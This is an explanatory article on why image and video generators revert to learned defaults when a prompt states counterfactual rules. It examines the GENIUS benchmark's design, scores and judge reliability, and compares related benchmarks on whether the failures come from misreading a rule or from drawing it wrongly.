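# Cognitive inertia in image and video generators

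## What it means for a generator to follow its training instead of the prompt

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture, and a video generator turns one into a short clip. Both learn from very large collections of captioned pictures or footage and tend to depict the world as those collections show it. This helps on most prompts but causes errors when a prompt describes a world with different rules.

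A prompt might read, "In this world an object's colour decides its weight. Red things are heavy and blue things are light. Draw a red feather and a blue anvil on a balance scale." Under that rule, the feather's pan should hang lower than the anvil's. A generator that follows its training draws a convincing red feather and a convincing blue anvil, but puts the anvil's pan lower. Everything in the picture is right except the tilt of the beam, which was the point of the request. The rule comes from *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of prompts with invented rules, which named this kind of error "cognitive inertia".

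The *prior*, or learned default, is what a model tends to produce because it was common in the training data. *Reversion* is an error in which the output shows the learned default instead of what the prompt asked for. A *counterfactual prompt* states a rule or fact that contradicts the real world. The prompt above is an implicit counterfactual prompt because the model has to work out the tilt. Adding "the feather's pan hangs lower" would make it explicit.

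### From caption to picture

Most openly documented image generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, a program takes a captioned image and adds random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the image completely. A neural network estimates the noise from the corrupted image and the caption, and the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can remove noise from an image so that it looks more like the pictures that usually accompany such a caption.

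The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a current system of this type with three main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. An autoencoder compresses images to a grid 16 times smaller along each side and expands the finished grid back into a picture. Between them, a transformer (the type of network also used in language models) denoises the small grid.

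Words influence the picture through attention, which lets each position in the image draw more or less information from each word of the prompt. In Stable Diffusion, an older and widely used generator, a separate attention layer computes one weight for every pairing of a word with an image position, as *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains. Qwen-Image-2.0 instead puts text and image into one sequence and runs both through the same transformer. In both designs, the word "red" applies to an obvious patch of the image, where the feather is. A rule about weight has no such patch, because it affects the angle of a beam only through an inference that combines the rule with the colours of two objects.

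To draw a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, in 40 steps for the full version of Qwen-Image-2.0. A number called the seed sets the starting noise, so a new seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), the network's first estimate of the finished image already contains the overall layout, the dominant colours and the placement of objects, so the seed can affect all three. A model that tilts the beam the wrong way in one picture may tilt it correctly in another, so showing that it reverts to its training requires measuring how often it does so over several seeds.

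Some errors probably begin in the text encoder, before any drawing. Stable Diffusion's encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), and accepts about 1,000. *Lens* (2026), which describes a generator with a 20-billion-parameter language model as its encoder, compared four small versions that differed only in the encoder and found that stronger language encoders improved prompt following. Many systems also rewrite the prompt before it reaches the generator. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a "prompt enhancer" that expands short requests into detailed ones, and the thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) adds reasoning and web search before the final image. Such a rewriter could work out that the feather's pan hangs low, turning an implicit counterfactual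 prompt into an explicit one, but it could also write the familiar tilt into the prompt.

A *unified multimodal model* is a single model that both interprets and produces text and images. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAGEL, an open model of this kind on which much of the research on cognitive inertia relies. The paper contrasts BAGEL with designs that connect a language model to an external image generator through a small adapter. The adapter compresses what the language model has computed into a few lists of numbers, which may lose detail from a long prompt with an unusual rule. BAGEL has no adapter. It uses one set of weights for understanding and another for image generation, but the two share attention in every layer, so the image generation process can use every word of the rule directly.

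The boundary between the designs is not sharp. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) count the earlier Qwen-Image as a unified model with "shallow fusion", because its image part works from the final internal state of a language model. Direct access to the rule also does not guarantee that the model applies it, as BAGEL's results on invented rules show below.

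### The prior as a distribution

A generator run with a thousand different seeds on the prompt "a feather and an anvil on a balance scale" will produce a thousand different pictures, presumably almost all with the anvil lower than the feather. The distribution of these pictures is the prior for those words, written p(x | s), the probability of each image x when the prompt contains only the scene words s.

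Ordinary use depends on such defaults. A short prompt leaves most details open, including the lighting, the material of the scale, the background and the tilt. A generator without a prior would have to choose all of these at random, and many of its scales would look broken. Developers deliberately strengthen these defaults. To train its prompt enhancer, the Qwen Team took detailed image descriptions, removed the lighting, texture, layout and background, and taught a language model to put such details back.

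Now add the rule, r. Bayes' theorem separates what the scene words contribute from what the rule contributes:

odds of default to requested picture, given s and r = (odds given s alone) ÷ k

Here k is the model's estimate of how many times more likely the rule's wording is to accompany the requested picture than the default picture. It measures how much the instruction shifts the odds.

A model can respond to an instruction and still fail to follow it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the scene words favour the default by 100 to 1, and that the rule shifts the odds towards the requested result by a factor of 20. The default still wins by 5 to 1, so it appears in 83% of images, down from 99% without the rule. Someone who looked at only a handful of images might conclude that the model had ignored the rule. An even split would require a factor of 100, and getting the requested result in 95% of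 images would require a factor of 1,900.

The source of a factor that large is not obvious. Captions mostly describe their pictures. The Qwen Team lists four kinds: general descriptions, transcriptions of text in the image, captions enriched with background knowledge, and structured captions for diagrams. None of these pairs an invented law with a picture that obeys it. A model trained this way gets plenty of practice connecting "red" with red things, but probably very little connecting "colour decides weight" with a tilted beam.

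### What guidance amplifies

Generators rarely sample from the plain distribution. Nearly all diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, that makes pictures sharper and closer to the prompt at the cost of variety. At every denoising step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

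ε_guided = ε(z, ∅) + γ · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

In this formula, z is the noisy image, c the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt, ε the network's noise estimate and γ the guidance strength. (Ho and Salimans write 1 + w for γ.) The program ignores the prompt when γ = 0, uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt when γ = 1, and goes past that estimate, further from the one for the empty prompt, when γ is above 1. One network can make both estimates because developers delete the captions from some training examples, 10% for Qwen-Image-2.0.

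In terms of probabilities, guidance approximately replaces p(x | c) with a reweighted version, which *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives as

p_guided(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^(γ−1)

The ratio in brackets is large for images that are much more likely with the prompt than with an empty one. So guidance amplifies the effect of the whole prompt, which includes the words "feather" and "anvil" as well as the rule.

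Guidance can work for or against the instruction. Assume the same invented odds of 5 to 1 for the default, the familiar tilt, with γ at 2. If an empty prompt would favour the default by 100 to 1, the full prompt has moved the odds towards the requested picture. Guidance extends that movement, making the odds 4 to 1 for the requested picture. If an empty prompt would favour the default by only 2 to 1, because the strong preference comes from the scene words, the full prompt has on balance made the default likelier. Guidance then raises the odds for the default from 5 to 1 to 12.5 to 1, or 93% of images.

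These figures rest on an idealised formula. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) showed that neither of two standard sampling procedures produces exactly the distribution the formula describes. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solved a simplified case exactly and found that guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each cluster of images belonging to the prompt. It also found that guidance pulls samples towards one prototypical image, which the model would generate from noise set to zero.

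An experiment on FLUX-Klein-9B, a current open generator, tested the pull toward the prototypical image. It used prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. As γ increased, the version in the prototypical image took a growing share, although some variety survived even at high settings. None of the prompts contradicted a default, so the experiment does not test whether the same pull favours the familiar picture when a prompt does contradict one, though this seems likely.

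### Four cases that look alike

An anvil in the low pan can come about in several ways, and only some of them involve a default that outweighs an instruction.

When a prompt leaves a detail open, a model that fills it in with a familiar default has not made an error. Reversion is when the model produces the default despite an explicit instruction. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both, using social stereotypes as the defaults. For each of 1,831 scenes, it has a neutral prompt, one requesting the stereotype and one requesting its opposite. When asked for "a mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man, which the wording allows. When asked for "a woman mover", it still drew a man in every image sampled.

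The benchmark includes only scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so it cannot show how common such defaults are in general. It is more informative about what happens once a default exists. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded in 97% of images and requests for the opposite in 54%. The stereotype appeared instead in 31% of the images that requested the opposite, compared with 2.8% in scenes where no neutral image showed it.

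The contrast between 31% and 2.8% is better evidence of reversion than the success rates are, because contrary requests succeeded at least as often where the default was strong. Where there was no default, contrary requests and requests for the stereotype each succeeded in only about 38% of images, perhaps because those scenes include more attributes that are hard to draw or recognise. But when contrary requests failed, the images mostly showed the stereotype if the default was strong and neither attribute if there was no default.

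A model can also misread the instruction, either by missing the rule or by drawing the wrong conclusion from it. In the odds calculation, k is then close to 1, and the model produces the default much as it would if the prompt had no rule. The output still counts as reversion because the term describes only what the picture shows, but no instruction was competing with the default.

A generator can misread a prompt even when it has no default to fall back on. Niu and colleagues gave models arbitrary chains of rules, for example that the letter A stands for the number 1 and the number 1 stands for a cat, and asked them to draw the animal that A represents. Each chain came with two prompts that called for different objects, and a model scored only if it drew both correctly. BAGEL scored zero at all three levels of difficulty. When it first wrote out its reasoning as text, it solved 75% of the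 one-step pairs and 46% of the hardest. The letter A has no usual animal, so a strong prior is unlikely to explain the zeros. BAGEL could draw the animals, but it couldn't get from the rule to the object without writing the steps down.

Finally, a model may be unable to draw the result even when it has worked out the right answer. In *Uni-MMMU*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the outcome of simple physical, chemical and biological processes, and scored the written prediction separately from the picture. BAGEL described the correct outcome in 57% of cases and drew it in 28%. For a combination of GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's image model, the figures were 91% and 62%. These tasks follow real-world laws, so what the models had learned about how the world behaves should mostly have helped. A correct description with a wrong picture therefore doesn't prove that a model followed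 its training instead of the prompt.

The term *missing ability* covers any failure that would occur even if no learned default competed with the instruction, whether the model fails to understand the rule or to draw the result. This distinction affects how a failure should be repaired. The Qwen Team sorts its generator's failures by cause and addresses missing knowledge through the training data, misunderstood instructions through the prompt enhancer, and alignment problems through reinforcement learning. It has no separate category for a default that outweighs an instruction. A successful rewrite of the prompt would not reveal the cause either, because stating the tilt outright spares the model an inference it could not make, but also raises k for a model that had made the inference and was outweighed by its default.

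## The GENIUS benchmark, where prompts redefine physical rules and symbols

GENIUS, the source of the rule that colour decides weight, is a set of 510 hand-made test items released in February 2026 by An and colleagues at Peking University and four other institutions. Each item gives an image generator a rule, symbol or preference that holds only within that prompt, and the generator must produce a picture that applies it. The best of the 12 generators they tested scored 57 out of 100 overall. The term "cognitive inertia" comes from their remark that models often reverted to learned defaults when the instructions contradicted world knowledge.

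The strongest generators score lower on items that redefine physical rules or symbols than on the rest of the benchmark. Whether learned defaults cause this is much less clear, because the benchmark doesn't isolate their effect.

### Fluid intelligence and inhibition

GENIUS stands for Generative Fluid Intelligence Evaluation Suite. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge a person already has, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An and colleagues apply this distinction to image generators. They argue that a model that draws a flawless cat after seeing a vast number of cats in training is displaying crystallized intelligence, and that earlier image benchmarks mostly measured this kind of intelligence.

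The team took three abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential classification of human cognitive abilities, and wrote items for each:

- Inductive inference (86 items) means working out an unstated pattern from examples.
- Abstract reasoning (213 items) means applying a rule or symbol that the prompt has just defined.
- Adaptive inhibition (211 items) means setting aside established knowledge when the context calls for it.

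The claim about cognitive inertia rests on the adaptive inhibition items. In psychology, inhibition means suppressing a habitual response in favour of another, so failure on these items may be read as a sign of habit. A generator would also fail if it misread the rule or could not draw the result.

The label "fluid intelligence" also needs some caution, and is best read as a description of what An and colleagues set out to test. Psychologists infer fluid intelligence in people partly from how scores on many different tests rise and fall together. An and colleagues report no such analysis for generators, and no human scores on their items, although they describe the tasks as effortless for people.

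### What the items ask for

The items fall into five tasks, all of which mix text with images and are designed to require both. In the inductive inference task, the prompt shows pictures in several styles along with a user's reactions, and the generator has to produce a new picture in the style the user seems to prefer.

Two tasks cover abstract reasoning. In the symbol task, a prompt might define a function f as an instruction to make an object melt, then apply f to a pictured teapot. The generator has to connect the letter with its new meaning, identify the object, and draw a melted teapot that is still recognisable as the one in the picture. Some other items use objects to stand for numbers in arithmetic, according to *The Second Half of Unified Models*, a blog post by the benchmark's creators. In the image-rule task, a picture serves as the symbol. For instance, a plain blue square might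 mean "remove this object".

The team deliberately chose symbols and image patches with no established meaning. This makes the two tasks roughly similar to a *prior-free control*, a version of a test item built from unfamiliar elements so that no learned default applies. The match is imperfect because, although the letter f has no usual picture, a teapot does, and solid teapots are far more common than melted ones. A model could understand f correctly and still tend to generate a solid teapot.

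The other two tasks cover adaptive inhibition. Items in the *prior-conflicting* task state a new "common sense" rule that contradicts the real one, such as that colour decides weight. The generator has to find the rule, check each object's colour, infer which object is heavier and then draw a visible consequence of that weight. At the last step, its learned default would produce a different picture.

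The *double-meaning* task, which the team calls multi-semantic generation, uses phrases with a literal and a figurative reading. A "green hand" can be a novice or a hand with green skin, and the surrounding text and images determine which the picture should show. The task doesn't involve physical laws, but a model that strongly prefers one reading may still default to it, which will be correct in some contexts and wrong in others.

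### How the scoring works

A *judge model*, a vision-language model that scores generated images, gave each image 0, 1 or 2 points on up to three metrics. The team converted these points to a scale of 0 to 100. The main judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

*Rule compliance* measures whether the picture shows what the rule requires. The judge compares the picture with a human-written hint that describes the correct result, so it does not have to solve the item itself. *Visual consistency* measures whether objects from the reference images remain recognisable, and applies only where an item requires this. Several open models, including BAGEL, sometimes returned a reference image unchanged, so the team added a check that gives exact copies a consistency score of zero. *Aesthetic quality* covers realism, lighting, anatomy and visible flaws.

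The overall score weights the metrics 6 : 3.5 : 0.5:

overall = 0.60 × rule compliance + 0.35 × visual consistency + 0.05 × aesthetic quality

With these weights, a beautiful picture that preserved every object but completely ignored the rule would still earn 40 points out of 100. The rule compliance score is therefore more useful than the overall score for studying inertia.

To check Gemini's ratings, five human experts rated a random sample of 100 pictures from Nano Banana Pro and BAGEL on the same metrics. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.96 for Nano Banana Pro and 0.97 for BAGEL. The average difference was between 0.06 and 0.11 points on the two-point scale, depending on the metric, or at most 5.5 points out of 100. This agreement is close, but it was measured across all the tasks together, and a sample of 100 that followed the benchmark's proportions would contain only about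 20 prior-conflicting pictures.

### Scores by task

The table gives the rule-compliance scores that An and colleagues report for 11 generators, ordered by overall score. The first four and SeeDream 4.0 are commercial models from Google, ByteDance and OpenAI, and the others are open. The table leaves out Qwen-Image, whose published results list the same three scores for two tasks, which looks like a copying error.

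| Generator | Implicit patterns | Symbols | Image rules | Prior-conflicting | Double meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 66.86 | 71.38 | 76.67 | 52.97 | 35.45 |
| SeeDream 4.5 | 70.00 | 62.91 | 58.33 | 40.10 | 35.00 |
| Nano Banana | 56.47 | 60.46 | 68.33 | 35.50 | 30.28 |
| GPT-Image | 58.14 | 58.82 | 49.17 | 43.50 | 28.64 |
| Emu3.5-Image | 41.86 | 34.97 | 24.17 | 26.24 | 32.87 |
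| FLUX.2-dev | 34.30 | 35.76 | 39.17 | 25.25 | 29.82 |
| OmniGen2 | 29.07 | 25.33 | 11.67 | 23.76 | 19.27 |
| BAGEL | 26.74 | 29.61 | 22.50 | 22.28 | 33.49 |
| GLM-Image | 32.94 | 22.37 | 27.50 | 20.30 | 17.73 |
| SeeDream 4.0 | 12.05 | 21.57 | 40.00 | 30.69 | 30.73 |
| NextStep-1 | 10.74 | 11.33 | 21.50 | 15.49 | 12.80 |

Nano Banana Pro shows the pattern behind the inertia claim most clearly. It scores above 70 when a symbol or image has no prior meaning, 53 when a rule contradicts common sense and 35 on double meanings. Its aesthetic scores are between 90 and 97 on all five tasks, including 90.59 on rules that contradict common sense and 95.00 on double meanings. The team calls this contrast an "illusion of competence" because the pictures look professional whether or not they follow the rule.

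The contrast between rule-compliance and aesthetic scores is real, but the judge's instructions exaggerate it. For rule compliance, the judge must treat "close enough" as a failure, and a single wrong detail rules out the top mark. For aesthetic quality, it may give the top mark despite a small flaw and should give zero only to an unusable picture. The top aesthetic mark also requires objects to follow the laws of physics, which seems a poor fit for a task that asks for pictures that break them. A picture that correctly follows a prompt for a feather that outweighs an anvil could lose aesthetic points. Aesthetic quality is only 5% of the total, so this hardly affects the overall score, but a picture of the ordinary world can still get a high aesthetic score on a prior-conflicting item.

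### Whether the pattern holds across models

An and colleagues write that performance on the two adaptive inhibition tasks is consistently lower than on the others. This is true of all four top-scoring models, and also of FLUX.2-dev and GLM-Image. It is not true of the other five in the table. BAGEL's highest rule-compliance score is on double meanings, and its scores on prior-conflicting items and image rules are practically identical. (The blog post's version of the results gives BAGEL only 17.24 on prior-conflicting items, but it appears to have swapped that figure with the one for visual consistency.)

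Some of the gaps are also small given the number of items. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 153 symbol items and 101 prior-conflicting items. If these were random samples from larger pools, Nano Banana Pro's 18-point gap between the two tasks would be about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. BAGEL's 7-point gap would be little more than one standard error and could easily be noise.

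Weak models are poor subjects for this comparison. A generator that scores below 30 when f means "melt" has trouble applying new rules even when the symbol has no competing meaning. Many of its failures on the colour-and-weight rule probably come from that same difficulty.

SeeDream 4.0 reverses the expected order, scoring 30.69 on prior-conflicting items and 21.57 on symbol items. Its visual consistency on symbol items is 3.44, compared with 41.09 for SeeDream 4.5, so it seems to have made almost no use of the reference images. It would then fail any item that depends on a pictured object, whatever the rule. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against inertia, and a small gap in the expected direction would also be weak evidence for it.

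The format of the prompts may have contributed to this. Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana and BAGEL received prompts with the images placed within the text. The other models can't process such prompts, so they received the text and images separately. When the team tried both formats on the three models that accept either, the overall scores differed considerably. Comparing one model's scores across tasks is therefore safer than comparing different models, although a change of format could still lower scores on some tasks more than others.

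### What a lower score on prior-conflicting items can mean

The best models still show a substantial gap between the two tasks, and its cause is unclear. The prior-conflicting task differs from the symbol task in more than having a default to override. "f means melt" specifies the visible change directly, but "Colour decides weight" describes a hidden property, so the generator has to infer how weight affects the scene. That extra inference could lower the score by itself.

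Separating these explanations requires a *matched control*, a version of a test item that differs only in whether the learned default gives the right answer. Psychologists' tests of inhibition, such as the Stroop test, include one. Participants in the Stroop test name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink than in red ink. The task is the same in both cases, so the difference reflects the habit of reading.

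The colour rule allows a similar comparison. With red still heavy and blue still light, a prompt could ask for a blue feather and a red anvil, and the correct picture would show the anvil's pan lower, as usual. If a model drew this correctly but failed when the colours were swapped, its default assumption about which object is heavier would be affecting the result. If it failed equally often on both, that assumption is unlikely to be the main problem. GENIUS contains no such pairs, so its scores cannot be used to tell whether models fail because a rule conflicts with their prior knowledge or because the task is hard in general.

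The benchmark also doesn't record what the wrong pictures show. A picture can lose marks because the anvil hangs low, but also because the feather is missing, the colours are wrong or the model has copied a reference image. Only the first is reversion. Dai and colleagues counted how many of their failed images showed the stereotype. An and colleagues report average scores but no equivalent count, so they give no figure to support the word "frequently" in their claim.

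The averages don't show how many pictures were fully correct, because a partly correct picture earns half marks. Nano Banana Pro could have scored 52.97 on prior-conflicting items by following the rule perfectly in about 53% of pictures and failing completely in the rest, or by following it perfectly in about 6% and partly in all the others.

It is also unclear how the judge would mark a typical reversion. Under the instructions, a picture scores zero only if it lacks the main subject or does the opposite of the hint, and one point if the subject is present but details are wrong. A picture of a red feather and a blue anvil with the wrong pan hanging low could fit either description. Some clear reversions may therefore have earned half marks, so the score may understate how often the model ignored the rule's consequence.

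### Double meanings

The double-meaning task also complicates the inertia explanation. Seven of the 11 models in the table, including the four best, score lower on it than on prior-conflicting items, and SeeDream 4.0 scores almost the same on both. The double-meaning task doesn't conflict with physical knowledge, so it should not be harder if such conflict were the main source of difficulty in the benchmark.

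An and colleagues extend their claim to "remapped semantics", so they could reply that these phrases have default readings too, which is plausible. A model that chose between two readings at random would be right half the time, but no model in the table scores above 36. A strong preference for one reading would produce low scores if most contexts required the other.

But a low score could also mean that the hints required several details beyond the right reading, or that the models misread the context. The published scores combine items that required a literal reading with items that required a figurative one. Scoring them separately would help distinguish these explanations. If models revert to the literal reading, they should fail many figurative items and few literal ones, while general confusion should affect both.

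### What happens when the rule is removed

One experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of the rule itself. The team gave Nano Banana Pro only the final instruction of each item, without the context that defined the rule. Rule compliance fell most on implicit patterns, symbols and image rules, where the model could not have guessed the missing information. It also fell significantly on prior-conflicting items, and less on double meanings, where a model can pick the right reading by luck.

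The shortened prompt contained no rule to follow, so the fall on prior-conflicting items is not a return to learned defaults, although An and colleagues describe it as an inevitable one. The experiment is more informative about k, the factor by which a rule shifts the odds towards the requested picture. If the context had no effect on Nano Banana Pro's output, removing it would have changed nothing. The rule therefore appears to influence the model on at least some items, although part of the fall may come from losing the reference images that were also in the context.

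The same data could show whether most of the remaining errors are reversions to the model's default. They would be if the failed pictures made with the rule looked like the pictures made without it. That comparison would not show whether the model misread the rule or understood it but followed its default anyway. The team's other experiments, which used hints, comprehension questions and changes to the model's attention, address that question more directly.

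### A second judge

An and colleagues also scored every picture with a second judge, the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They describe it as stricter and report that the models' relative performance stayed largely the same. The overall ranking did barely change. The scores for individual tasks changed a good deal, as the rule-compliance figures for six of the models show:

| Generator | Symbols, Gemini | Symbols, Qwen | Prior-conflicting, Gemini | Prior-conflicting, Qwen |
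|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 71.38 | 69.93 | 52.97 | 28.22 |
| SeeDream 4.5 | 62.91 | 62.11 | 40.10 | 26.80 |
| Nano Banana | 60.46 | 58.52 | 35.50 | 22.24 |
| GPT-Image | 58.82 | 59.15 | 43.50 | 27.72 |
| BAGEL | 29.61 | 16.01 | 22.28 | 6.93 |
| SeeDream 4.0 | 21.57 | 19.93 | 30.69 | 11.39 |

For the four best models, the two judges' scores differ by at most two points on symbols but by 13 to 25 points on prior-conflicting items, so one judge being stricter overall does not explain the difference. Under the second judge, Nano Banana Pro's gap between the two tasks grows from 18 points to 42, and SeeDream 4.0's reversal disappears. The second judge's scores therefore fit the inertia claim much better.

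The judge may also default to familiar arrangements. A vision-language model might mark a correct picture of a feather outweighing an anvil as wrong because it reports the anvil as heavier. Such errors would lower scores on prior-conflicting items in particular. Gemini could err in the other direction if the hint led it to report a correct result that the picture did not show. Nano Banana Pro, from the same company as Gemini, loses the most points when the judge changes, and its lead over GPT-Image on this task shrinks from 9.5 points to 0.5.

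The human ratings favour Gemini's figures but are not conclusive. An average error of 5.5 points or less is far too small to account for a difference of 25, but prior-conflicting items make up only about a fifth of the benchmark. In the extreme case where all of Gemini's errors fell on those items, the average error there could reach 28 points. Human ratings of the 101 prior-conflicting pictures from Nano Banana Pro would resolve the question with little effort. Until then, the best model's score on the most relevant task could be anywhere from the high twenties to the low fifties.

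### Later generators

In May 2026, An and colleagues extended the GENIUS leaderboard to 14 models by adding Mind-Brush and Gen-Searcher, two agentic systems that use Qwen-Image to make the final picture. The leaderboard does not include later generators such as Nano Banana 2, Seedream 5.0 Pro or GPT-Image-2.5.

Those three do appear in *GenOlympiad* (2026), a harder benchmark from October with separate categories for counterfactual instructions and symbolic systems. Nano Banana Pro still leads the closed models in both categories, so its GENIUS results are less dated than the model's age suggests. It scores 23.9 out of 100 overall on GenOlympiad under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking.

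Under strict marking, an older model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, scored 7.0 on counterfactual instructions and 10.5 on symbols, the same order as in GENIUS. But it scored lower on physical consistency (5.1) and on tasks requiring real-world knowledge (3.9), where learned defaults should mostly help. These categories are no better matched than the tasks in GENIUS, but the scores show that ordinary physics can be at least as hard for a generator as invented rules. A low score on counterfactual prompts is therefore not enough to identify a learned default as the cause.

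## Whether the GENIUS failures come from misreading the rule or failing to draw it

A generator that draws the anvil's pan too low may have misread the rule about colour and weight, or it may have understood the rule and failed to draw it. An and colleagues give both explanations. In the abstract of the GENIUS paper, they attribute the failures to "limited context comprehension rather than insufficient intrinsic generative capability", but when discussing their experiments they mainly blame "an execution gap rather than comprehension deficits".

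"Comprehension" probably means different things in the two statements, which would otherwise contradict each other. The experiment behind the second statement tested whether a model could pick out the right description of a picture. The first statement seems to be about whether the model takes in enough of the prompt to draw the picture. A model could understand a rule well enough to answer questions about it, but not precisely enough to draw a picture that follows it.

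An and colleagues suggest that models may understand a rule but fail to draw it, and offer two possible reasons. Prompts that mix text and images may contain more visual detail than a model can capture. The architecture may also pass too little of what the model has understood to the part that draws. Neither reason involves a learned default, so even a confirmed execution gap would not by itself be evidence of inertia.

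### Hints, plans and second attempts

The team tried several ways of helping Nano Banana Pro and BAGEL. In two of them, people wrote hints for each item, first as text alone and then with images added so that nothing necessary was missing. The others relied on the model itself. For "pre-planning", the team switched on a reasoning mode before the model drew. For "post-reflection", they had the first picture evaluated and gave the model the result so it could try again.

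The hints raised scores substantially, and helped Nano Banana Pro far more than BAGEL. Planning and reflection helped both models only marginally.

Nano Banana Pro improved a lot when given hints, so it could draw many of the pictures it had previously got wrong. A plan is in effect a hint the model writes for itself, so the small gain from planning suggests that its own plans usually lacked what the human hints supplied. This fits the abstract's diagnosis. BAGEL often failed even after people told it what to draw, which fits the execution gap better. The two diagnoses may therefore be roughly right about different models.

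Like any prompt that states the result outright, the hints do not show how much of the problem comes from learned defaults. Comparing scores on the symbol items and the prior-conflicting items would be more informative. With a complete hint, a model does not have to infer anything on either task. If it still scored lower on the prior-conflicting items, misreading the rule could not explain the difference, although some pictures might be harder to draw. An and colleagues discuss the effect of hints on the benchmark in general and do not make this comparison.

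### Recognising the right answer

The execution-gap diagnosis rests mainly on multiple-choice questions. For each item, An and colleagues asked models what the target picture should look like. The correct option was the human-written hint that the judge uses to score rule compliance, and the team wrote three wrong options. Models often chose correctly but drew the wrong picture, which the team calls "know-but-cannot-draw".

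A model that missed the rule entirely would be right about a quarter of the time by guessing. Scores well above that show that the model can use the rule in some way, but guessing still inflates them. A model that could answer 60% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 70%.

Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. A generator given the colour rule has to infer that the tilt of the beam will show weight. A model answering the question can read this in one of the options and only has to check it against the rule. If the wrong options describe missing objects or wrong colours, the model can eliminate them without using the rule. An option describing the familiar outcome, with the anvil's pan lower, makes a better test because the model has to reject its default in favour of the rule. Even then, a model might choose the strangest option simply because the prompt is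 strange.

The two tasks also require different amounts of work. A multiple-choice answer is simply right or wrong, while a picture loses its top mark if a single detail is wrong. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure the size of the execution gap.

Finally, answering and drawing are separate runs of the model. When answering a question, BAGEL may work out that the feather's pan hangs lower, yet never reach that conclusion when generating a picture. A correct answer shows that the model can make the inference when given answer options, but not that it had done so before it drew.

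### When the model writes the answer first

A model gets no help from answer options when it has to describe the outcome in its own words. On the *Uni-MMMU* science tasks, GPT-4.1 combined with OpenAI's image model still seemed to have a large execution gap, with 91% of its descriptions correct but 62% of its pictures. However, when Zou and colleagues replaced the combination's own intermediate results with the reference ones, image accuracy rose to 84%.

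Better intermediate results removed 22 of the 38 percentage points of failures, so the image model could draw most of the pictures it had missed. The written descriptions had probably left out something the model needed, even though the judge accepted them. The remaining 16 points are the clearest cases of a model failing to draw what it has been told.

In *RealUnify*, Shi, Dong and colleagues (2025) separated the two steps on 600 prompts that require reasoning before drawing. In the direct test, the model drew the picture straight from the problem. In the stepwise test, it first solved the problem in text, then used its solution as the instruction for the picture. They also tested a pair of specialists, with Gemini 2.5 Pro solving the problem and GPT-Image-1 drawing the solution. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures.

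| Type of problem | BAGEL, direct | BAGEL, text first | Specialist pair, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 46 | 74 | 93 |
| Common sense | 70 | 80 | 86 |
| Mathematics | 23 | 26 | 43 |
| Logic | 29 | 37 | 70 |
| Science | 21 | 29 | 53 |
| Code | 7 | 40 | 91 |
| All | 32.7 | 47.7 | 72.7 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that unified models have the knowledge these tasks require but fail to use it when they draw directly. BAGEL's results support this for world knowledge. In one example, it worked out in text that it had to draw a lightsaber, and then drew one. But world knowledge and code account for two-thirds of BAGEL's total gain from writing the answer first. It gained only three to eight points on mathematics, logic and science, which are closer to applying an invented rule. Most other open models gained little overall, with OmniGen2, for instance, going from 30.3 to 32.5.

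The specialist pair scored 43 on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro could presumably solve most of the calculations, so many of the errors probably arose when GPT-Image-1 had to draw the result. In other cases the reasoning was at fault. Shi and colleagues show an example in which BAGEL failed when it used its own intermediate answer and did better when given the correct one.

BAGEL gained 15 points here but improved only marginally with planning on GENIUS. One likely reason is that *RealUnify* relies on facts BAGEL could have learned in training, while a GENIUS rule exists only in the prompt. The stepwise test also uses the written solution as the instruction, so the model draws from a much simpler prompt than a GENIUS item with several images.

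### When the picture departs from the reasoning

A stronger test of the execution gap scores the reasoning and the picture from the same attempt. *ROVER* (Liang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this on 908 tasks that give a model one or more images and ask for a new image that requires reasoning, such as the result of a process or the solution to a puzzle. GPT-4.1 scored the written reasoning, the picture, and how well the two agreed.

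Nano Banana's written reasoning was best on logic and mathematics, where it scored 78.6, compared with 62 to 68 in the other three domains. Its pictures were worst on logic and mathematics, scoring 55.1, compared with 75 to 77 in the other domains. BAGEL's reasoning variant shows a similar gap between reasoning and pictures. Its reasoning scored about the same on logic and mathematics (57.7) as on natural science (58.1), but the agreement between its reasoning and its pictures scored 26.2 on logic and mathematics and 64.2 on natural science.

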